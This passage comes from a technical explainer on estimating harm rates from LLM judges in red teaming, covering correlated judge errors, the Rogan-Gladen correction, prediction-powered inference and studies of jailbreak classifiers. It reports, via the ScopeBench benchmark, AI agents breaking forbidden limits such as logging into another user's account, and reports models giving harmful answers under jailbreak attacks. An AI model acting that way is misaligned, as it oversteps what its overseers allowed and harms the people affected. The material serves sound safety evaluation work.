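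where k is the number of judges. On the main dataset, the mean correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. The first five judges already provided 1.96. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.6.

Kohli also simulated judges that voted independently, with the same individual error rates as the real panel and on items of the same difficulty. Their majority vote would have been right 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, a shortfall of 22 percentage points, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two datasets, the shortfalls were 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the best single judge beat the panel.

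The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore informative, but far less so than it would have been if the judges were independent. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous.

These tasks mainly involved language inference, not judgments of harm. The sample also included many items on which people disagree, and a judge's "error" on those items may be a defensible reading. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

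*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and added 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel of models with various prompts, used to label data for online shops.

| Study | Task | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Language inference, three datasets | 9 | 2.18 to 2.48 |
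| Kohli | Choosing the better of two responses | 9 | 1.99 |
| Li and colleagues | Language inference, three datasets | 32 | 1.97 to 2.23 |
| Li and colleagues | Toxicity of comments | 32 | 1.68 |
| *SynthAVE* | Labels for online shops | 21 | 2.6 |

The toxicity result is the closest of these to red teaming, though rating a comment is easier than deciding whether a disguised answer gives real help with a weapon. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports moderate correlations between the verdicts of jailbreak judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts correlations between judges' quality scores into a similar formula and gets 1.4 to 2 votes. Neither result measures shared error, because judges also agree when they are all correct.

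### Discounting the three flags

One rough way to discount agreement between judges is to use the effective-votes formula. With a mean error correlation of 0.39, three judges count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.39), or 1.69 votes. If each effective vote multiplies the odds of harm by 18, three flags multiply them by 18 to the power of 1.69, or about 130. At a 1% base rate, the probability of harm is then about 57%, compared with 98% if the judges' errors were independent.

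This is only a heuristic. The formula describes how much an average varies, not how strongly unanimous flags indicate harm, and 0.39 comes from a different task. A mean correlation also doesn't determine how often all three judges wrongly flag the same output. Suppose the judges give identical verdicts on a random 39% of outputs and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two is again 0.39, but all three now flag 79.6% of harmful outputs and 1.96% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 41 and the probability of harm is 29%.

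A team with a calibration set can skip the heuristic and treat the panel as a single judge by counting how often all three judges flag harmful and harmless outputs. If all three flag 80 of the 100 harmful outputs and 8 of the 400 harmless ones, a unanimous flag has a likelihood ratio of 40, whatever the reason for the shared mistakes. A set this small can reveal that the judges' mistakes are dependent, but it is too small to establish that they are independent. Three independent judges would all wrongly flag only about one in 8,000 harmless outputs, so even finding no such case among 400 would be weak support for a ratio of 5,832.

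### Modelling the shared errors

Kohli tried to correct for correlated errors by combining votes with Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting, but neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. On the main dataset, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote.

Neither method models the causes of shared mistakes, but Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) do in *CARE*. They assume that judges' scores reflect both a response's true quality and hidden factors that sway many judges at once, such as the response's length. They look for these factors in the correlations between judges' scores, without using human labels. Their method reduced error most on a response-rating task, by 26.8% compared with majority vote.

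On the same toxicity data that Li and colleagues sampled, majority vote was right 69.1% of the time, Dawid-Skene 73.5% and the better version of CARE 77.8%. On a test of which of two responses is safer, majority vote was right 69.8% of the time and Dawid-Skene only 54.8%. The two versions of CARE reached 73.1% and 69.0%, while an older method that, like Dawid-Skene, ignores shared factors reached 73.5%. Modelling shared error can therefore help, but a team would need labelled outputs to know which version to trust.

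CARE also needs a rule for choosing which hidden factor to treat as true quality. By default it uses the strongest one, assuming that judges' scores depend more on quality than on anything else. This assumption may fail in red teaming. If an unsafe prompt raises most of the judges' scores, as it does Qwen3Guard's, the strongest shared factor could be how alarming the prompt looks. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the right factor.

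### Choosing more varied judges

In the *SynthAVE* panel, judges from different model families had less correlated errors than judges from the same family (a mean correlation of 0.34 versus 0.53), so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel also beat each of its members, despite having only 2.6 effective votes.

Kohli found a smaller difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Better models may therefore make a panel more accurate without making the judges' agreement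 more informative.

Even adding a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, which are built for grading, tended to be wrong on the same cases. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) looked at groups of three models on three question-answering benchmarks. In every group, some member was right where the best one was wrong, but majority vote beat the best member in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of groups on the three benchmarks.

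Choosing judges that overlap less brings modest gains. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less redundant ones. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but they measured the gain on the same items they had used to choose the judges.

### Sending disagreements to people

Human review of the disputed items would fix most of the panel's errors on Kohli's main dataset. The panel was wrong on 280 items, and about 251 of those were among the 681 disputed ones. If people resolved every dispute correctly, accuracy would rise from 72.0% to 97.1%, but they would have to review two-thirds of the items.

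Judges on a safety panel can disagree often. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven judges label about 563,000 responses to adversarial prompts. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the responses that no judge flagged or that at least five did removed 45.4% of the data. Having people review the removed responses would have meant about 256,000 reviews.

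Much of this disagreement was systematic. Judges that check whether the model complied with the request often differed from classifiers that check for listed types of harm. A majority vote among such judges partly determines what counts as harm, which the policy's writers should decide. Agreement was lowest (kappa 0.095) for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, so dropping disputed responses could remove many of the results from that type of attack.

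Reviewing only the disputes also leaves every unanimous mistake uncorrected. If the three judges that act as copies on 39% of outputs review 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, they unanimously flag about 80 harmful outputs and 194 harmless ones. Even if people settle every dispute correctly, 71% of the unanimous flags are wrong. People therefore also need to review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, including both flags and non-flags.

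Human labellers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a team treats their labels as the truth, the judge's measured sensitivity and false positive rate describe its agreement with the labellers. The team can correct for this if it knows the labellers' error rates and if the labellers and the judge err independently. If both misjudge the same responses, the judge looks more accurate on the calibration set than it is.

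## Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

The standard way to estimate a harm rate from a flag rate comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

### Solving for the harm rate

The correction starts from the equation given earlier for the expected flag rate:

flag rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

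Collecting the terms that contain the harm rate gives:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × harm rate

For the judge in the running example, this is 5% + 0.85 × harm rate, so each percentage point of real harm adds 0.85 points to the flag rate. Solving for the harm rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

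With 8% of responses flagged, the harm rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%, which is about 71 harmful responses out of 2,000. The judge flags 90% of these, or about 64, so only about 40% of its 160 flags are right.

A measured rate needs correcting even when the judge usually agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the true labels 95% of the time can still produce a rate up to five percentage points too high or too low. The judge in the example is right on about 95% of the campaign's responses, yet its flag rate is more than twice the harm rate. Correction can also change how attacks rank. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, multiplying the success rates by the judge's precision moved the attack with the highest rate to last place.

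### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The corrected rate depends on three measured proportions, and each has its own sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate as the sum of three terms, divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²:

- flag rate × (1 − flag rate) ÷ number of judged responses
- (1 − harm rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of harmless calibration outputs
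- harm rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of harmful calibration outputs

In the running example, the terms are:

| Source of uncertainty | Outputs | Term | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 2,000 | 0.0000368 | 25% |
| Specificity | 400 | 0.0001105 | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 100 | 0.0000011 | 1% |

The terms add up to 0.000148. Dividing by 0.85² gives a variance of 0.000205, and its square root is the standard error, 1.43 percentage points. The simple 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.7% to 6.3%. An interval around the raw flag rate would run from 6.8% to 9.2%, which is much narrower and excludes the corrected estimate.

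The corrected harm rate depends most on the judge's specificity, because nearly all the responses are harmless and the false positive rate applies to all the harmless ones. If the judge had wrongly flagged 28 of the 400 harmless calibration outputs instead of 20, the corrected rate would be 1.2%. With 12 wrong flags, it would be 5.7%. Changing the sensitivity to 80% or 100% would move the estimate only to 4.0% or 3.2%. Collecting more red-team responses wouldn't help much. Even with an unlimited number, the interval would run from 1.1% to 6.0%.

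For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, computed by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two calibration counts, and about two of each to the flag count, then shifting the centre slightly. In the example, the interval runs from 0.4% to 6.2%. In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration outputs, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

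Anyone using the paper's formulas for red teaming has to watch the coding. Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive result. If a correct response is a harmless one, their sensitivity is the specificity used here, and their specificity is the sensitivity used here. Their version of the example starts with the 92% of responses that the judge passes as harmless:

(0.92 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 96.5% harmless

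This agrees with a harm rate of 3.5%. Someone who kept their error rates but used the 8% flag rate would get −2.4%. The formula works with either coding if all the inputs use the same one.

### Dividing the human labels between harmful and harmless cases

Since specificity contributes most of the variance, most of the labels should go to harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the best split when the judge is nearly perfect:

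harmless labels ÷ harmful labels = (1 ÷ flag rate − 1) × √(false positive rate ÷ miss rate)

The miss rate is one minus sensitivity. In the example, the rule gives 11.5 × √0.5, or about eight harmless labels for each harmful one. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 20 to one. The ratios differ because the rule uses the flag rate in place of the harm rate, and here the flag rate is more than twice as high. The choice of ratio barely affects the interval, as the table shows for a budget of 500 labels.

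| Harmless labels | Harmful labels | 95% interval, plus or minus |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 3.4 points |
| 400 | 100 | 2.8 points |
| 445 | 55 | 2.7 points |
| 476 | 24 | 2.7 points |

The last row leaves only 24 harmful outputs for measuring sensitivity, which is risky if the judge misses more than expected. Lee and colleagues suggest first estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind, then allocating the rest of the budget.

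Finding harmful outputs to label is harder, because nobody knows which outputs are harmful until someone reads them. If a team picked them only from the outputs the judge flagged, it would leave out every harmful output the judge missed, and the judge's measured sensitivity would be 100%. The team can sample flagged outputs more heavily, but it must also sample unflagged ones and then weight the counts to match the proportions of flagged and unflagged outputs in the campaign.

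### Prediction-powered inference and the efficient estimator

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the team draws the labelled responses at random from the campaign, the share that people find harmful is also an estimate of the harm rate. Rogan-Gladen doesn't use this estimate, but two newer methods do.

Suppose people label 500 more responses, drawn at random from the same campaign as the 2,000. The judge flags 50 of them, 20 of which are harmful, and misses two harmful ones. People therefore find 22 harmful responses, or 4.4%, while the judge flags 10%.

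Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's flag rate on the 2,000 unlabelled responses, which is 8%, and subtracts the difference between the judge's flag rate and the human rate in the labelled sample. That difference is 10% − 4.4%, or 5.6 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.4%. This method doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity, and it is unbiased however poor the judge is, if the labelled sample is random.

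The efficient-influence-function estimator takes its name from a statistical tool that measures how much each observation moves an estimate. "Efficient" means that, in large samples, no comparable estimator has a smaller variance. For yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the share of harmful responses among the labelled flags, 20 of 50, or 40%.
2. Find the same share among the labelled non-flags, 2 of 450, or 0.4%.
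3. Give every response the share that matches its verdict, and average over all 2,500. With 210 flags in total, the average is 3.8%.

For scores and ratings, the general method also adds the average difference between the human labels and these predicted values, but that difference is zero here.

The estimates differ because the labelled sample by chance had a higher flag rate than the rest of the campaign, 10% compared with 8%. Prediction-powered inference lowers the 4.4% rate from human labels by the full two points, as if every extra flag were a harmful response. Only about 40% of flagged responses are harmful, so the efficient estimator lowers the rate by 0.6 points. Rogan-Gladen gives 2.0% on the same data.

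PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, scales the adjustment up or down. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with the best scaling, PPI++ matches the efficient estimator for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples. Maximum likelihood, which finds the harm rate and error rates that make all the data most probable, also matches it. They also prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

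Their formulas give the following 95% intervals for the running example, with 500 random human labels and 2,000 further verdicts from the judge.

| Method | Plus or minus |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.6 points |
| Efficient estimator | 1.4 points |

Two of the corrections give worse estimates than ignoring the judge. When harm is this rare, the judge's false flags outnumber the harmful responses, and correcting for them adds more noise than the extra verdicts remove. The efficient estimator avoids this by weighting the verdicts according to how informative they are.

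Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of 2,000 items, with judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. The efficient estimator and PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient estimator and PPI++. The judge in the running example is much more accurate, so its Rogan-Gladen interval is only about twice as wide.

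They also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. For each of three pairs of models, there were between 414 and 494 comparisons, and a random 10% served as the calibration set. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Width |
|---|---|
| Efficient estimator, PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |
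| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they covered most of the range from 0% to 100%, so they gave almost no information about it. These judges predicted human votes poorly, and each calibration set had fewer than 50 labels. By a standard calculation, those labels alone would give an interval about 25 percentage points wide, so even the best methods gained little or nothing from the judge.

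### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much any unbiased correction can gain from a judge. The limit depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²) labels used without the judge. In the running example, the squared correlation is about 0.33, so 500 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts can give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 750 human labels alone. With only 2,000 verdicts, the equivalent is about 680 labels.

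Their main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the saving is at most a factor of two. In a safety test, the model's "accuracy" is the share of its responses that are safe. The model in the example gives safe responses 96.5% of the time and its judge is right only about 95% of the time, so the limit applies. It will often apply in red teaming, because a well-behaved model gives few unsafe responses and the judge would have to make even fewer errors to avoid the limit. In experiments on exam questions and chat responses, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

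Lee and colleagues asked when Rogan-Gladen gives a smaller variance than using the same number of labels on a random sample of the test responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat responses, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough. At the running example's harm rate and sensitivity, their condition requires a specificity of about 97.6%, but the example's judge has a specificity of only 95%.

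### Whether old calibration labels can be used again

Rogan-Gladen's main advantage is that it can use labels from outside the campaign. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and the campaign, but allow the harm rate to differ. Under this assumption, Rogan-Gladen is valid apart from sampling error, while the other methods can be biased.

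The running example's original calibration set, which is 20% harmful by design, shows how large the bias can be.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 3.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Average excess of flags over harmful labels | 6.0% |
| Efficient estimator | Share of harmful outputs among flags and among non-flags | 11.1% |
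| Human labels alone | Harm rate | 20% |

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true rate at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased. Chen and colleagues draw their calibration labels at random from the test data, which rules out such a difference in true rates, and leave the case where the two sets differ to future work. The two papers recommend different methods largely because they assume different sources for the calibration labels.

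Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, challenges the assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. If they change, reusing the old error rates biases the corrected rate, and the bias grows as Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) shrinks. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 7% of a second model's harmless responses, but the team corrects the model's flag rate using the old 5%. If 3.5% of the model's responses are harmful, the judge flags 9.9% of them all, and the corrected rate is 5.8%. The second model looks considerably worse than the first, although both are equally harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some attacks could have a similar effect, because strings of nonsense characters may lead a model to write confused answers that judges mistake for successes.

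Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, with two judges marking answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, each judge had a fairly similar J on both models. In biology, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In simulations with a J of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

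Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. However, two judges with the same J can need different corrections. If sensitivity rises from 90% to 92% while specificity falls from 95% to 93%, J stays at 0.85, but correcting with the old error rates gives a harm rate 2.4 percentage points too high. Comparing false positive rates directly is therefore more useful when harm is rare.

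*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more general check for judges' scores. For each new model, people label some of its responses, and the team tests whether the average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores is zero. If it isn't, the team should recalibrate or make no claim about the level of the rate. The difference can change even when the prompts are identical, since a new model may write longer answers or use a style that the judge favours.

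Such checks reduce the benefit of reusing old labels. Even with 480 harmless responses from the new campaign, a team could measure a false positive rate of 5% only to within about two percentage points. A team that has labelled that many randomly drawn responses can use them in the efficient estimator and no longer needs the old calibration set. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when new labels are unavailable, or when earlier tests have shown that the judge's errors are stable across similar models and attacks.

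### Negative rates, useless judges and zero flags

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the measured false positive rate. If the judge had flagged only 80 of the 2,000 responses, or 4%, the corrected harm rate would be (0.04 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or −1.2%. If the true harm rate were 1%, chance alone would make the estimate negative in about a quarter of tests with the same sample sizes.

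A negative estimate can also mean that the error rates are wrong for this campaign. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate. Cutting the estimate off at zero, as Lee and colleagues do with their intervals, gives a possible value but doesn't show that harm is absent. A Bayesian model avoids impossible rates without a cutoff.

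A corrected rate can be above zero and still be too imprecise to tell us much. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which a separate study measured on only 32 women without HIV.

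Estimates become unstable when a judge is close to guessing. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%, the difference J is 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. The judge then flags the same share of responses whatever the harm rate is, so no correction can recover the harm rate from its verdicts.

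Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by constraining maximum likelihood so that the harm rate stays between 0 and 1 and each of the judge's error rates stays within a 75% interval estimated from the human labels. The constraints reduce variance but add bias if the true error rates lie outside the intervals. In their tests, mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. Applying the constraints separately to responses grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

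When the flag rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, even when the judge has missed real defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the agent's automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

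The judge could record a problem without the gate failing the conversation. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate never used the judge's notes or scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge also had no suitable category for many of the problems it recorded. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts, it filed 113 under "brand voice".

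Zhang and colleagues conclude that a measured rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without human data. That is right for this gate, which caught almost none of the confirmed defects. But if a judge has been shown to catch 90% of harmful responses and flags none of 2,000, harm is probably rare.

They also illustrate the correction with a similar hypothetical gate that flags 10% of conversations. If its sensitivity is 18% to 22% and its specificity is 95% to 100%, the corrected defect rate is between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough guide, because they had not measured specificity, and their sensitivity figure counted recurring types of defect instead of individual conversations.

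### ScopeBench and the corrected rate as a check

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) reports a corrected rate alongside the uncorrected one. The benchmark tests whether AI agents stay within their limits during security tests. An agent has to find a secret code that it can reach only by doing something its instructions forbid, such as logging in to another user's account. If it submits the code, it must have broken the rules. Otherwise, a judge reads the record of its actions and decides whether it broke them anyway.

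Across eight models and 1,440 runs with such limits, submitted codes proved 227 violations, and the judge flagged another 331. To measure the judge's errors, an expert who had not seen its verdicts labelled 100 of the runs without a submitted code, half of which the judge had flagged. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the 50 unflagged runs.

Without weighting, these counts give a specificity of 50 out of 64, or 78%. But the judge had flagged half of the runs counted here and only 27% of all the runs without a submitted code. Weighting the counts to correct for this gives a specificity of 90.5%. The estimated sensitivity is 100%, though it is based on only 36 violations.

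Caldwell and colleagues apply Rogan-Gladen only to the runs that the judge had to decide, then add the proven violations. For Claude Opus 4.8, the submitted codes proved violations in 9.4% of runs, and the judge flagged 22.7% of the rest. This gives a violation rate of 30.0% before correction and 22.6% after. The paper reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the result depends on an assumption.

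This choice is reasonable because little is known about the judge's errors. On an earlier set of 100 runs labelled by five people, the judge's specificity was only 65.4%, mostly because it flagged cases on which the labellers disagreed. Using that figure instead of 90.5% would make the Rogan-Gladen estimate negative for six of the eight models. Even with 90.5%, the estimate for one model, Trinity Large Thinking, is slightly below zero, so its corrected violation rate is just the 4.4% proven by submitted codes.

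The check also can't show whether the judge is harsher on some models than on others. The correction uses a sensitivity of 100% and the same specificity for all eight models, so it divides each model's rate of staying within the limits by 0.905, except that Trinity's corrected rate is capped. This leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, and testing that ranking would require separate error rates for each model.

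## How often judges err on red-team outputs

Old calibration labels can correct a new flag rate only if the judge errs on the new responses about as often as it did on the old ones. Several groups have compared judges with human labels on red-team outputs. Three of them tested the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The classifier is a language model trained to decide whether a response carries out such a request. It did very well in one study and about as well as guessing in another, partly because the studies chose their responses very differently.

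### Opposite errors on the same responses

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority label counted as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were small open chat models, which had to say yes or no when asked whether the response complied with the request.

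The paper reports precision, accuracy and sensitivity, which it calls "recall". Together these imply that 270 of the 596 responses (45.3%) were harmful, and they give the following rates for each judge.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flag rate | Flag rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
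| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The measured attack success rate for the same responses is 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier's errors are mostly false flags, while the chat models' errors are mostly misses.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which gives the last column. For the classifier, the result is close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction changes almost nothing, because 94% of that judge's flags were right. But it missed 83% of harmful responses, and as Gao points out, a precision correction can't account for those. Flag rate times precision is the share of responses that are both flagged and harmful, which equals sensitivity times the harm rate, so it still has to be divided by sensitivity to give the harm rate.

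Precision also changes with the base rate. In the running example's campaign, a judge with the classifier's error rates would have a precision of 18%, compared with 84% on the validation set.

These results are weak evidence about chat models in general, because Gao used small, compressed models, did not tune their instructions and tested no leading commercial model. Wan and colleagues compared eight judges with human labels. GPT-4o, with a prompt that stated criteria for harm and asked for a yes or no, matched the labels most closely, with an agreement beyond chance of 0.81. OpenAI's moderation tool, a trained classifier, had the lowest agreement, at 0.21.

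### The same classifier on other models

HarmBench's developers built the validation set to test the HarmBench classifier, so the conditions probably favoured it. Wan and colleagues ran it on two Llama models' responses to the same requests under the same attack. Their counts give the classifier's error rates on each model.

| Responses | Harmful by human label | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
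|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set | 270 of 596 | 97% | 16% |
| Llama-2 under attack | 22 of 520 | 77% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3 under attack | 26 of 520 | 38% | 0% |

A team that applied these error rates to a different set would get badly wrong harm estimates. The classifier flagged 1.9% of Llama-3's responses. With the validation set's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction converts that to a harm rate of −17%, which is impossible, so the team would at least notice a problem. With Llama-2's error rates, the correction gives 0.9%, which looks plausible but is far below the 5.0% rate from human judgments.

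The counts are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in the classifier's sensitivity between the two Llama models. Most of the gap comes from requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews, which account for 14 of the 16 harmful Llama-3 responses that the classifier missed. One person labelled all the responses, so part of the gap may reflect what that person counted as harmful misinformation.

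### When people label only the flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* covers more attacks and models. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both as plain requests and using four kinds of attack. An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first matches its other counts, since the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give the reverse percentages. The counts fit better with the paper's statement that responses become less common as the harm score rises from 1 to 5. If the counts are right, 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged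 were harmful.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma-27B. The judges were slightly less accurate on small models' responses than on large models', and no attack was consistently the hardest to judge.

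Accuracy also depended on the topic. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%. The average before this was 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a figure caption. The researchers picked those requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller on new responses.

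Because the sample leaves out most plain refusals, a team can't use these accuracies as error rates for a whole campaign. The study also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the responses it passed.

For the same reason, its corrected success rates are only partly corrected. They multiply each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses the judge missed. If the judge flags 160 responses with a precision of 22%, about 35 of them are harmful. The total number of harmful responses is then about 39 if the judge catches 90% of them, or 70 if it catches half, and labels on only the flagged responses are consistent with either total. The corrected ranking of attacks, in which the apparent leader fell to last place, also assumes that the judge misses the same share of harmful responses under every attack.

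### Error rates that include the misses

To measure how often a judge misses harmful responses, researchers must also label responses it did not flag. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked 600 jailbreak attempts against four leading models, including attempts their judge had not flagged. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response for compliance, relevance to the request and the number of items it contained from a list of harmful details. It flagged a response only if all three scores were high enough.

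This judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. Its miss rate was similar for the two models that gave harmful answers, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. The miss rate varied more by topic, from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33.3% for biological weapons. The false-flag rate was highest for chemical weapons, at 7.6%, and below 3% for every other topic. A team using this judge could perhaps reuse its error rates for a similar model, but would have to adjust them if the mix of topics changed.

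The other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave no harmful answers in the 200 responses that people checked, so the team could measure the judge's false positive rate on these models but not its sensitivity. Anyone who tests a well-defended model will probably have the same problem, and may have to use a sensitivity estimate from a weaker model, whose harmful answers could look quite different.

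The share of harmful responses a judge catches also depends on how the responses were sampled. For Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues chose the responses so that the judge had flagged about half. People found harm in 188 of the 194 flagged responses and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones, so the judge caught 76% of the harmful responses in the sample. If those shares held in a campaign where the judge flagged only 10% of responses, 35% of responses would be harmful and the judge would catch only 28% of them. As with the ScopeBench labels, a team should weight such counts by its campaign's flag rate.

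### False flags from repeated tries

Even a small false positive rate matters when a test counts a prompt as broken after one flag in many tries. If a judge flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses to a prompt. The judge in the running example has a false positive rate of 5%, so with 20 answers per prompt it would report about 64% of prompts as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

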